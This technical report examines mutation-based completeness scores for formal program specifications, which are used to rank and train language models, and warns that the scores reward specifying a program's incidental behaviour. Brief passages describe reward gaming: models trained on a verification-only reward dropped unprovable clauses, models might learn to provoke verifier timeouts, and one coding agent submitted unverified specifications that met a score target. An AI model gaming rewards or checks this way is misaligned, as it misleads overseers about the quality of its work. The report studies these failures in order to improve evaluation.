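# Mutation-based completeness scores for program specifications, and the risk of specifying a program's accidents

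## What do a specification, a mutant and a completeness score mean?

A formal specification describes what a program must do in a language precise enough for a computer to check. It has a precondition, which says which inputs are allowed, and a postcondition, which says which outputs are acceptable for those inputs. A program verifier tries to prove, by logic rather than by running test cases, that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that writing good specifications for 164 short programming problems took several person-weeks of expert effort. Language models can produce specifications with far less human effort, but then someone has to tell the good ones from the bad ones, preferably without reading each one.

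One popular method comes from software testing. Researchers take a program assumed to be correct, make many slightly altered copies of it, called mutants, and count how many the specification rejects. The share it rejects is its mutation score, which much of the literature calls its completeness. Researchers use such scores to compare language models and, more recently, to train them. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) admits a program into its training data only if the specifications inside it reject enough mutants. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a model in proportion to how many altered outputs its specification rejects.

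A program's behaviour includes details that the task didn't ask for. A function that finds a largest item in a list must return something when two items tie, and which one it returns may depend only on how the programmer happened to write the loop. A mutant that returns the other item would serve the user just as well, but a specification scores higher for rejecting it. So a score meant to catch vague specifications might also encourage models to specify such accidents. Whether it does is partly a question about incentives and partly an empirical question, and answering either requires exact definitions.

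### What a verifier proves

Much of the work on this subject uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method states its precondition after the keyword `requires` and its postcondition after `ensures`. In an example from the official Dafny guide, a method takes two integers x and y, returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`, and has the postcondition `less < x < more`. Dafny correctly rejects the method because y might be zero or negative. Adding `requires 0 < y` makes the proof succeed. The caller must establish the precondition. The method body may assume the precondition and must establish the postcondition at every point where it returns. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, write the same arrangement in an older notation, the Hoare triple {P} F(x) {Q}, where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Dafny also proves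 that the code terminates and never hits a run-time error, such as an array index out of range.

A successful proof covers every allowed input, which a test suite almost never does. But it shows only that every output of the code satisfies the specification, not which other outputs the specification would allow. The extreme case is the postcondition `ensures true`. Every output satisfies it, so it verifies for any program that terminates without a run-time error. Both Huang and colleagues and *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) use this to justify a second measure. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. The postcondition `0 <= y` holds for a method that computes absolute values, but the Dafny guide shows that it also holds for a method that returns 0 whatever the input. *MutDafny* (2025) gives a verified program that still verifies after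 a whole `if` block is deleted, even though it then always returns an empty list.

This weakness matters in practice because Dafny uses only a method's specification, not its body, when it checks code that calls the method. If the absolute-value method's specification says only `0 <= y`, a programmer who calls it on 3 cannot prove that the result is 3. It is therefore reasonable to want strong specifications, but verification alone does not measure their strength.

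### The running example

An exercise in the Dafny guide asks for a method that takes an integer array with at least one element and returns an index to the maximum. It makes a convenient test case. Here is one program that does the job:

```
method FindMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  i := 0;
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length {
    if a[k] > a[i] { i := k; }
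    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

(A version that verifies also needs loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through the loop and that Dafny relies on in its proof. They are hints for the verifier and no part of the specification.)

This program is the reference implementation, which means that the mutants are made from it and Dafny verifies the specification against it. It has two incidental behaviours, which are things it does that the task does not ask for. When several elements tie for largest, it returns the index of the first one, because the comparison is `>` and not `>=`. It also returns -1 for an empty array, an input the task excludes.

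The example deliberately uses the index of the largest value, which need not be unique, so a specification can be too strict by requiring a particular index. The largest value itself is unique, so specifying it exactly rules out no correct implementation. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a test file from the Dafny package, specifies a method that returns the largest value in a list and includes a lemma that this value is unique.

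A weak specification asks only for a valid index:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures  0 <= i < a.Length
```

The intended specification accepts every output the user would accept and no other:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures  0 <= i < a.Length
ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
```

The exact specification accepts only what the reference implementation returns:

```
ensures  a.Length == 0 ==> i == -1
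ensures  a.Length > 0 ==> 0 <= i < a.Length
ensures  a.Length > 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
ensures  a.Length > 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] < a[i]
```

The last line is the tie-break: everything before index i is strictly smaller. All three specifications are true of the reference implementation, so with suitable loop invariants all three verify. They differ in what else they admit:

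| Specification | Outputs admitted for `[3, 5, 2, 5]` | Outputs admitted for an empty array |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0, 1, 2, 3 | any |
| Intended | 1, 3 | any |
| Exact | 1 | -1 |

The last column contains "any" for inputs outside the precondition because, by convention, a specification allows every output for those inputs.

People do write the intended version. For example, DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs on Hugging Face, includes a `FindMax` whose specification matches the intended one above, apart from an extra check that the array is not null.

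### Mutants and the mutation score

Mutation analysis began as a way to grade tests. *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch) traces it to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, and the standard reference is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and runs the existing tests on the result, which is called a mutant. A test kills the mutant if it makes the mutant and the original produce different outputs. If no test does, the mutant survives, and the tester learns of a possible fault that the tests would have missed.

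*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, by Jia and Harman, gives two hypotheses for why such small changes can stand in for real bugs. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. The second is that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complicated ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), described the method as eliminating alternatives. The tester assumes that either the program or something close to it is right, then finds test data that distinguish the program from every neighbour that behaves differently.

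Zhu (1997) gives the score as

S = D / (M − E)

where D is the number of killed mutants, M the number of all mutants, and E the number of equivalent mutants, those that behave exactly like the original and that no test can kill. (Finding E is a problem in itself, which comes up again later.)

The idea of grading specifications as well as tests is older than language models. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes its use in model checking, a family of methods for verifying hardware and other systems. There, a specification covers a part of the system if changing that part makes the specification false. *MutDafny* applies the same idea to Dafny programs and checks mutants against the specification instead of a test suite. A specification that rejects a mutant is said to kill it. *KBSpec* (2026) computes its completeness score this way, dividing the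 number of mutants that fail verification by the number of non-equivalent mutants.

A mutant can be a whole program or an input paired with an altered output, such as `[3, 5, 2, 5]` with 0. SpecRL's "spectests" are pairs like this. Yang and colleagues combine the two forms by running mutated programs and keeping the outputs that differ from the correct program's.

Five mutants of `FindMax`, picked by hand, show how the score behaves:

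| Change to the code | What the mutant does | Weak | Intended | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i := 0` becomes `i := 1` | ignores the first element | killed | killed | killed |
| `>` becomes `<` | returns the index of a smallest element | survives | killed | killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | returns the last index among ties | survives | survives | killed |
| `return -1` becomes `return 0` | returns 0 for an empty array | survives | survives | killed |
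| `k := 1` becomes `k := 0` | compares the first element with itself, then carries on as before | survives | survives | survives |

(The weak specification kills the first mutant because of one-element arrays, where 1 is not a valid index.)

The last mutant is equivalent to the reference implementation, so it is left out of the denominator. The weak specification then scores 1/4, the intended one 2/4 and the exact one 4/4. The score correctly ranks the weak specification last, but it ranks the exact specification above the intended one only because the exact one also rejects two mutants that do what the user asked. The `>=` mutant is an acceptable variant, meaning it behaves differently from the reference implementation but still solves the task. The mutant that returns 0 differs only on an input the task excludes, so whether it counts as equivalent depends on whose list of allowed inputs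 is used.

In ordinary mutation testing, the `>=` mutant would do no harm. A tester kills it by adding an input that contains a tie, which makes the test suite a little more thorough. A specification can kill it only by forbidding an output. The same formula is used for tests and specifications, but a higher score for a specification means more restrictions on what programs may do, and the formula doesn't distinguish the restrictions the user wanted from the others.

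Kills can also be spurious, because a verifier sometimes fails when the program satisfies the specification but it cannot find a proof. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports a mutant that failed only because OpenJML, a verifier for Java, could not prove a range check in the altered code. That one failure gave an empty specification a score of 0.09. Altered outputs are probably less prone to spurious kills. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* tries an altered output only after the verifier has proved the specification for the correct one. Since the two proof attempts differ in a single concrete value, a failure on the second is fairly strong evidence that the specification rejects the altered output. This argument is plausible, but the paper offers it as a conjecture.

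### Strength as inclusion of sets

The comparisons so far become easier to state with sets of input-output pairs. Three sets matter:

- A(S), the pairs that specification S admits. Following Huang and colleagues, (x, y) belongs to A(S) when Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) is true.
- B(P), the pairs that program P produces. A deterministic program contributes exactly one output for each input.
- U, the pairs the user would accept. For inputs the user never asked about, U contains every output.

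A specification S is stronger than T when A(S) is a proper subset of A(T). Verification establishes that B(P) ⊆ A(S). For the running example, with P the reference implementation, everything lines up in a chain, and the two inclusions are strict:

B(P) = A(exact) ⊂ A(intended) = U ⊂ A(weak)

Underspecification means that A(S) contains a pair outside U, so the specification allows an output the user would call wrong. Overspecification means that U contains a pair outside A(S), so the specification rules out an output the user would accept. A specification can have both faults at once, and a single number for strength cannot represent that combination. For example, a specification that requires -1 for the empty array and accepts any valid index for every other array is overspecified on the empty array and underspecified everywhere else.

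Adding a `requires` clause makes the precondition logically stronger but the specification as a whole weaker, because the specification then admits any output on the inputs the clause excludes. *Spec-Harness* gives the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification for it with a precondition that was too strong, excluding valid characters such as "+", and a postcondition that was too weak. Repairing the specification means weakening the precondition and strengthening the postcondition, and both changes shrink A(S).

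### Two opposite meanings of completeness

Huang and colleagues call a specification sound when B(P) ⊆ A(S), which the verifier checks, and complete when A(S) ⊆ B(P), meaning it allows nothing the program cannot produce. They say explicitly that both properties are relative to the program and that they are not trying to recover any intent the code leaves out. A specification with both properties has A(S) = B(P), which makes it the exact specification if the program is deterministic.

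Two benchmarks for language models use "completeness" in the opposite sense. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares generated postconditions with a reference specification that people have checked. A postcondition is complete if it accepts every output that the reference accepts for a valid input, and sound if it accepts no others. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms for postconditions in the same way, but uses the informal task description as the standard. In the notation above, completeness in these benchmarks means U ⊆ A(S) on valid inputs.

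So SpecRL and Verina differ both in the direction of the inclusion and in what they compare the specification with. The exact specification of `FindMax` is complete for SpecRL, but its postcondition is incomplete for Verina because it rejects index 3 for `[3, 5, 2, 5]`. The postcondition `ensures true` is incomplete for SpecRL and complete for Verina. When a paper reports that a model improved "completeness", readers have to check which sense it measured, since an improvement in one can be a loss in the other.

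The two benchmarks also use different terms for preconditions. Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition complete if it accepts all valid inputs, while Ye and colleagues call that property soundness. Ye and colleagues consider a specification sound if only correct programs satisfy it, and they reason that a precondition allowing more inputs demands more of the program, so fewer programs satisfy it. Either choice is defensible, but "precondition completeness" scores from the two benchmarks measure different things.

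The binary-search example in Agarwal and colleagues shows that whether a clause belongs in a specification depends on the standard of comparison. Their task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. A postcondition that allows any matching position is therefore unsound, and the intended specification includes a clause requiring the first one. In `FindMax`, a very similar clause is an accident of the code, and only the task description distinguishes the two cases.

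From here on, this report uses "completeness" in SpecRL's sense. A specification's completeness score is its mutation score. The score estimates program-relative completeness, which is the property that A(S) ⊆ B(P). A perfect score on a finite set of mutants is evidence for this property but does not prove it. A specification that rejects outputs the user would accept is incomplete in Verina's sense, but this report calls it overspecified.

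### Learning from a verifier's verdict

Training a model on such scores means reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each answer a number called its reward, and the training algorithm then makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A verifier can supply the reward, since its verdict is automatic and hard to argue with. Huang and colleagues use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which judges each answer against the others in its group. For G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

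Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a specification that verifies and 0 for one that does not, and that three answers out of four verify. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the three gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth about −1.73. If one of the three is the weak specification of `FindMax` and another the intended one, training reinforces them equally. If all four verify, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Adding a completeness score to the reward breaks these ties. But the advantage depends on an answer's place in its group and not on its quality alone, so training makes even a good specification less likely whenever it scores below the group's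 average.

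## How is the score computed and used as a training reward?

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had models turn a function's description into assertions about its return value. They needed a measure that would give the assertion `true` a low score. They wrote that the ideal target would be the program's strongest postcondition, but that this is too hard to compute. (For a deterministic program, the strongest postcondition is the exact specification, accidents included.) Instead, they measured the share of faulty programs that an assertion catches. To get faulty programs, they had a language model write many solutions to the same task and kept the ones that disagreed with the reference implementation, and with one another, on at least one test. This method works only for assertions that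 a computer can run, which excludes many Dafny specifications. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Shuvendu Lahiri avoided that limit by altering up to five outputs per test and using the verifier to check whether the specification rejects each one. On a task that asks for the elements two lists share, human reviewers had labelled a GPT-4 specification as strong, but it scored only 0.6 because it accepted `[4]` and `[5]` on a test where the shared elements are 4 and 5.

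### Altering the code or altering the output

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs. For each program, a model writes specifications in the Java Modeling Language (JML), whose `requires` and `ensures` clauses work much as they do in Dafny. The tool Major then makes small changes to the program's code to produce altered versions, called mutants, and the verifier OpenJML checks each mutant against the model's specifications. The score is the share of mutants for which OpenJML returns anything other than "ok".

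Le-Cong and colleagues compared this score with human judgement. Annotators read 20 model-written specifications and judged 8 complete, with a mean score of 0.91 ± 0.08, and 12 incomplete, with a mean of 0.77 ± 0.19. They also picked the fuller specification in each of the 66 possible pairs of incomplete ones. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. This is decent evidence that the score separates vague specifications from fuller ones, though the sample is small and the two groups' scores overlap. The comparison provides no evidence about strictness, because Le-Cong and colleagues call a specification complete if it states every functional property that holds for the program. By that definition, a complete specification of `FindMax` includes the tie-break.

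*Spec-Harness* alters only the output. It replaces the body of a method with a stub that assumes a particular input and returns a particular value, then uses OpenJML to check the stub against the specification. For integers, the altered values are the true output plus or minus 1 or 2, and 0. On `[3, 5, 2, 5]`, where `FindMax` returns 1, this rule gives 2, 0, 3 and -1. The weak specification rejects only -1. The intended one rejects everything except 3, which is an acceptable output because index 3 holds the other 5. The exact one rejects all four, including the acceptable output that the rule produced.

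Altered outputs have some practical advantages over altered code. If the program is deterministic, an altered output is never equivalent to the original, whereas altered code may behave exactly as before. FormalBench filters out equivalent mutants, but a hand check of 232 that passed the filter found three. Verification is also easier with altered outputs, since a stub contains no loops to reason about. But an altered output tests the specification on only one input, while the specification can catch altered code on any allowed input where the code goes wrong.

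How a tool alters outputs also determines which accidents can affect the score. For the shared-elements task, Lahiri notes that `[5, 4]` is as acceptable as `[4, 5]`. Lahiri's tool changes an array by dropping or inserting an element and never just reorders it, so a specification doesn't score higher for fixing the order. A tool that shuffled arrays would give a higher score to a specification that fixes the order.

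### What counts as a rejection

FormalBench counts every failed proof as a kill, even if OpenJML timed out. *Spec-Harness* examined 55 specifications that FormalBench's method can score and found that only 27% of the kills came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Timeouts accounted for 32%, and other verification failures in the altered code for 40%. Yet on those 55 specifications, FormalBench's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of completeness, compared with 0.45 for Spec-Harness's own postcondition score. So a noisy count of kills can still rank specifications fairly well. Using it as a training reward is riskier, because a model could learn to write specifications that make the verifier time out.

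Spec-Harness avoids the problem by attempting two proofs for each altered output, one that the specification accepts it and one that the specification rejects it. Only a successful proof of rejection counts as a kill. If neither proof succeeds, the output is excluded from the denominator.

The framework reports four scores instead of one, so that a low score points to the clause that needs repair:

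- Postcondition correctness is the share of real outputs that the specification accepts.
- Postcondition completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects.
- Precondition correctness is the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits.
- Precondition completeness is the share of invalid inputs that the precondition excludes.

A specification can pass verification and still score poorly. Of 14,934 specifications that OpenJML accepted, only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. Houdini, a template-based tool that predates language models, had the highest verification rate, 94.2% on the SpecGenBench benchmark, but it reached 0.75 on both scores for only 2% of the tasks. Most of its preconditions excluded every valid input, so the verifier had nothing to prove.

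All four scores use the reference implementation as the standard. An input is valid if the reference implementation returns normally on it. `FindMax` returns normally on an empty array, so a specification with `requires a.Length > 0` would score lower on precondition correctness whenever the tests include the empty array. The exact specification would score the maximum on both postcondition measures, because every "real output" in the tests comes from the program it describes.

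SpecRL runs the specification to decide whether it kills an altered output. It turns the condition Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) into an ordinary Boolean function, which it evaluates on the input and the altered output. The result is always true or false, so there are no timeouts to interpret. The clauses must be executable, a requirement that removed 17.0% of the otherwise usable programs from the main training collection. On ten sample programs, Huang and colleagues measured an average of just under one second for execution and 7.7 seconds for the equivalent proofs. This difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a system must score thousands of candidate specifications.

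### A reward that stops at a reference

Before SpecRL, *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) rewarded specification strength in a simpler way. It trained Qwen2.5 models, a family of open-weight language models, to add specifications to Dafny programs. At first it rewarded only code that compiled and verified. The models learned to leave out whatever they could not prove, so the verification rate rose while the quality of the specifications kept falling.

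Yan and colleagues therefore added what they call a subset reward, which depends on a reference specification stored with each program. To earn it, a generated specification must pass two checks, both of which Dafny attempts to prove:

Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_gen

Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_gen ⇒ Post_ref)

The first implication means the generated specification allows every input that the reference allows. The second means that, on those inputs, it allows no output that the reference forbids. Together they imply A(generated) ⊆ A(reference), so the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference.

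The reward is all or nothing. If the reference is the intended specification of `FindMax`, the weak specification earns nothing, while the intended and exact specifications both earn the full reward. Adding the tie-break to the intended specification therefore doesn't change a model's reward.

The quality of this reward depends heavily on the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references in the training data, and the pipeline kept those that verified, without a human checking each one. A vague reference is therefore easy to match. Models can also write stronger specifications than the reference, though they earn no extra reward for doing so. For about 8% of the evaluation programs, at least one of the trained model's 128 attempts contained a meaningful postcondition that appeared neither in the training data nor in the model's attempts before reinforcement learning. In one of Yan and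 colleagues' examples, a method called `ApplyFading` multiplies each input by a factor, and the new postcondition states the whole formula, including the constant 4.0 from the code. This is more informative than a statement about the length of the output, but a user might not want a specification to fix the number 4.0.

### How SpecRL builds its tests

SpecRL replaces the comparison with a reference by a set of spectests, which Huang and colleagues build once, before training starts. The process begins with a Dafny program that already has a specification. After choosing one method in the program, SpecRL proceeds as follows:

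1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, proposes inputs, five per method by default. The inputs should cover different paths through the code and boundary cases, including cases near or outside the limits of the existing precondition.
2. SpecRL runs the method on each input and records the output. The language model never supplies the correct answer.
3. The language model proposes altered outputs, three per input by default, aiming for values that a weak specification might let through.
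4. SpecRL removes duplicate pairs and any test that fails to compile or run.
5. A second model, GPT-5.1, looks for program-impossible outputs that the existing specification still accepts. If it finds a weakness, SpecRL repeats the earlier steps with that weakness in the prompt.

As a sanity check, the existing specification must also accept every output that SpecRL observed. The main collection contains 4,663 programs and 54,284 spectests, about 12 per program. Building the spectests for this collection and two smaller ones cost about $250 in model access fees.

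Huang and colleagues ask the model for "wrong" outputs, but they can guarantee only that each one differs from what the program returned. No step checks whether an altered output would also solve the task. A model that understands the task may well avoid such outputs anyway, but searching for outputs that the existing specification fails to reject makes them more likely. If that specification is already the intended one, the user would accept every output it fails to reject. Ideally, GPT-5.1 would then call the test suite adequate and stop, which the procedure allows. The paper does not report how often acceptable variants end up among the spectests.

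The precondition `requires a.Length > 0` means that the method need not handle empty arrays. In the first step, SpecRL deliberately tries inputs that violate such preconditions, and if the method happens to return a value, SpecRL bases a test on that value.

### The reward, on two examples

During training, the model sees a program without its specification or loop invariants and has to write both. It gets no description of the task, so apart from names and other hints in the code, it has nothing from which to infer what the user wanted. SpecRL gives each answer the reward

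r = r_extract + r_compile + r_verify + r_spectest

An answer earns 0.05 if it contains a Dafny file, another 0.15 if the file compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. It then earns a further 0.50 times the share of spectests that its specification rejects. Each stage runs only if the previous one succeeded, so an answer that fails verification gets at most 0.20, however good its specification is.

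An answer receives zero reward if it changes the program or contains an `assume` statement, which tells Dafny to accept a claim without proof. It also receives zero if it uses trivial clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without this second rule, an empty specification would receive 0.50 for verifying, more than a serious attempt whose proof fails. However, the reward does not penalize a specification that rules out an acceptable output.

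Huang and colleagues explain the reward with a method called `Max`. It takes an array of natural numbers and returns the largest value m, or -1 if the array is empty. Three of their four spectests pair the array `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` with 14, 100 and 3. The fourth pairs an empty array with 99. The table shows the rewards for several candidates, along with the advantages they would have if these four made up a whole group. (In practice SpecRL samples eight answers per program.)

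| Candidate specification | Spectests rejected | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| For non-empty arrays, m is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 | −0.16 |
| The same, and m is one of the elements | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | +0.65 |
| The same, and m is -1 for an empty array | 4 of 4 | 1.000 | +1.06 |
| As in the row above, but the proof fails | not run | 0.200 | −1.55 |

The specification in the second row is clearly better than the one in the first row, which lets `Max` return 100 for an array whose largest element is 5. Training would make the first specification less likely even though it verifies.

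The step from the second row to the third is more doubtful. For a user who never passes an empty array, the second specification is already the intended one, yet it scores 0.125 below full marks. To earn the rest, a specification must restrict the result for an empty array. `m < 0` would be enough to reject 99, but the obvious clause is `m == -1`, which Huang and colleagues give. They describe `requires a.Length > 0` as too strong because the method has well-defined behaviour on empty arrays. The -1 may be a deliberate signal, since no natural number is negative, or it may be a value that a programmer typed to make the function return something, and the code would be the same either way.

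Their other example shows the reward working well. The method `findItem` searches a list for an item with a given name and returns a boolean, `found`. The reference specification requires the list to contain a matching item if `found` is true, but requires nothing if `found` is false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference rejects 2 of 8 spectests, the ones that change a correct false to true.

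A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's added a clause requiring `found` to be true if the first item matches. This specification rejects 5 of 8 spectests. It is also provably stronger than the reference, so it already earns the maximum reward, and strengthening it further would not increase the reward. The model trained with SpecRL wrote that `found` is true exactly when some item in the list matches, which rejects all 8.

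Here a user would want the extra strength. A search has only one right answer for each list and name, so every altered output is wrong. The same formula thus rewards both adding the missing half of the search specification and specifying the -1 in `Max`.

### What training changed

Huang and colleagues began with Qwen2.5 models that Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned on Dafny, and trained them on 4,389 programs. Their main test set, DafnyComp-Spec, consists of 232 longer programs built from programming-contest problems. The abstract reports improvements of 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness for the 7-billion-parameter model. These are relative changes, measured with eight attempts per program. The absolute numbers are more modest:

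| 7B model on DafnyComp-Spec | Before reinforcement learning | After SpecRL |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, one attempt | 18.15% | 24.30% |
| Completeness, eight attempts | 21.35% | 27.00% |
| Verification success, eight attempts | 11.21% | 16.81% |

With a single attempt, the trained model produced a specification that verified 10.40% of the time. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, did so 11.10% of the time, but its completeness was lower, at 19.60%. The reward modelled on Re:Form left completeness at 17.58%, slightly below the starting point. SpecRL also raised single-attempt completeness on a second set of 107 programs, from 13.75% to 16.54%.

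Verification improved even though stronger specifications are usually harder to prove. Huang and colleagues point out that many of these programs contain several methods, so a vague specification for one method can make the proof of its caller fail. A reward for verification alone only partly captures this benefit of stronger specifications.

In an ablation, Huang and colleagues removed parts of the reward and retrained the 1.5B model. Completeness for one attempt was 22.24% with the full reward and 19.11% without the spectests. Removing the verification stage raised it to 29.42%, the highest of all, but verification success dropped below the 1.72% that the model had achieved before any reinforcement learning.

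For example, the postcondition `ensures false` rejects every output, including the right one, so it would pass every spectest. Only the proof requirement rules it out. Verification therefore prevents a specification from forbidding what the reference implementation does, but not from forbidding other outputs that the user would accept. The program never produces those outputs, so the proof still succeeds.

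The ablation also suggests that the completeness measure includes unverified answers, since a model whose answers rarely verify could hardly score highest otherwise. Some of the gain in the main results may therefore come from specifications that are false or unproved. Huang and colleagues also report the share of specifications that are provably at least as strong as the reference. With one attempt, this share doubled for the 7B model, from 2.93% to 5.87%, which supports the claim that the specifications became stronger. But none of their measures would go down if a model began to specify ties or return values for bad input.

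### Thresholds and feedback

A mutation score can also influence a model without being a reward. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* uses one to filter training data. Its specifications are checkpoint assertions, which are conditions inside a Python program that must hold whenever execution reaches them. For instance, a program that merges overlapping intervals might assert, just before the merging loop, that the intervals are sorted by starting point.

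A teacher model adds assertions to a program that passes all its tests. It receives feedback on which assertions failed and how many mutants each one caught, and it can revise them several times before submitting. The program enters the training data only if every assertion holds on all the test runs that reach it and catches at least 90% of the relevant mutants. A mutant is relevant to an assertion if the altered line comes before the assertion in the program and execution still reaches the assertion. A smaller model is then trained to imitate the accepted programs.

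This design encourages specifying accidents less than SpecRL's reward does. An assertion that catches 90% of its mutants counts as much as one that catches them all. A mutant also enters the pool only if it passes at least one test and fails at least one, so an acceptable variant gets in only if at least one test rejects it. That can easily happen when a test compares the output with a single expected answer. The 10% margin is enough only if acceptable variants are rare. If the pool held the four non-equivalent mutants of `FindMax`, the intended specification would score 2/4 and miss the threshold.

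The resulting models write assertions that catch far more mutants. The completeness of checkpoint assertions rose from 0.17 to 0.78 for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder and from 0.26 to 0.68 for the 32B version. Correctness, or whether the assertions hold on correct programs, improved less, from 0.28 to 0.44 for the 7B model and from 0.63 to 0.81 for the 32B model. Every assertion in the accepted training examples had held on every run that reached it, but the 7B model still writes many assertions that are false of correct programs, so the filter on the training data evidently carries over only partly to what the model writes later.

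*SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had already used the same cycle of trying, revising and submitting, but without training a model. After an attempt, the model receives feedback on whether its postcondition holds on the tests and what share of the mutants it catches. If the share stays too low, the feedback can include the surviving mutants. One task is to return the greatest integer in a list that occurs at least as often as its own value, or -1 if there is none. Under simple retries, the model kept writing postconditions that began with "the result is -1 or". A program that always returns -1 satisfies these. When the model could explore before submitting, it found the missing condition, that -1 is correct only if no integer qualifies. In this case the task itself asks for -1, so a specification should say exactly when the function returns it.

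*Spec-Harness* gives coding agents its four scores and prompts them to submit once both postcondition scores reach 0.75. With this feedback, OpenAI's Codex wrote a verified specification that met the target for 75% of SpecGenBench tasks, up from 60%, and for 41% of a sample of 120 FormalBench tasks, up from 25%. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on SpecGenBench, but its verification rate there fell from 86% to 74%. Across both benchmarks, it submitted a specification that met the target but did not verify for 37 tasks.

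The final scores come from tests that the agents had not seen, so the agents can't have fitted their specifications to particular test cases. But the unseen tests and the feedback both record the behaviour of the same reference implementation. If an agent learned from the feedback to specify an accident of that program, its score on the unseen tests would rise.

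## Which behaviours of a program are incidental, and who decides?

How much a completeness score can mislead depends on how much of a program's behaviour the task leaves open. Integer sorting leaves no choice of output, because a list of integers has only one sorted version. A specification can therefore fix the output completely without ruling out a correct program. Other tasks leave much more open, usually in one of a few familiar ways.

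### Where correct programs can differ

Each row of the table pairs a loose postcondition, which allows any reasonable result, with a tight one, which describes what one particular program does.

| What the task leaves open | Loose postcondition | Tight postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Which free address a new symbol gets | `addr !in used` | `addr == count + 1` |
| The order of a directory listing | `multiset(r) == multiset(files)` | `r == files` |
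| The order of records with equal keys, after sorting `s` by key | `SortedByKey(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(s)` | the same, and `forall k :: WithKey(r, k) == WithKey(s, k)` |
| The value that means "not found" | `x !in a[..] ==> i < 0` | `x !in a[..] ==> i == -1` |
| The integer square root of a negative number | `n >= 0 ==> r*r <= n < (r+1)*(r+1)` | the same, and `n < 0 ==> r == 0` |
| Which way to round half of an odd number | `-1 <= 2*r - x <= 1` | `r == x / 2` |
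| How a queue stores its elements after the first one leaves | `Contents(q) == old(Contents(q))[1..]` | `q.items == old(q.items) && q.gone == old(q.gone) + 1` |

(Here `count` is the number of addresses in use, `files` is the listing in the order the program happens to produce, and `WithKey(r, k)` is the sequence of records in `r` that have key `k`. A multiset records how often each element occurs but not the order.)

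The address example comes from Cliff Jones's *Systematic Software Development Using VDM* (1990), a textbook on the Vienna Development Method, which uses preconditions and postconditions much as Dafny does. A compiler has to give each new symbol an address, and Jones's postcondition requires only that no other symbol has that address. An implementation can keep the symbols in a list and use each one's position as its address, so the fifth symbol always gets address 5. Changing that output from 5 to 7 would be acceptable, like returning the other index in a tie.

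Order is easy to specify by accident, because a list is often the most convenient way to write down a collection. Jones describes the official definition of the programming language PL/I, which contains many sequences but no sets because some people felt that sets might be too abstract for a standards organization. The definition never uses the order of some of these sequences, but a reader has to go through the remaining 300 or more pages to find out which.

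Sorting records is a subtler case. Suppose a program sorts (2, Ana), (1, Ben) and (2, Cem) by number. Ben comes first, but either Ana or Cem can come next. A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, so Ana comes before Cem, while an unstable sort may swap them. Requiring stability leaves only one acceptable output for every input. This is often unnecessary, but someone who sorts a staff list by surname and then by department probably expects surnames to stay in order within each department.

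A task can require a program to respond to an error without settling how. Jones considers an operation that removes and returns the first element of a queue. It could handle an empty queue by returning a special value, nil. Jones objects that this forces a decision about how to report errors, when some programming languages have exceptions for this and others don't. The alternative is a notation that names the error and leaves how to signal it to the implementation. If an input meets two error conditions, either report is acceptable, so the programmer can check the conditions in any order.

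A precondition goes further and excludes the input. Jones finds restrictive preconditions realistic for operations inside a system, where the surrounding code guarantees them, but not for operations that might receive any input. A function may therefore need defined behaviour on an empty array if it is in a public library, but not if its only caller never passes one.

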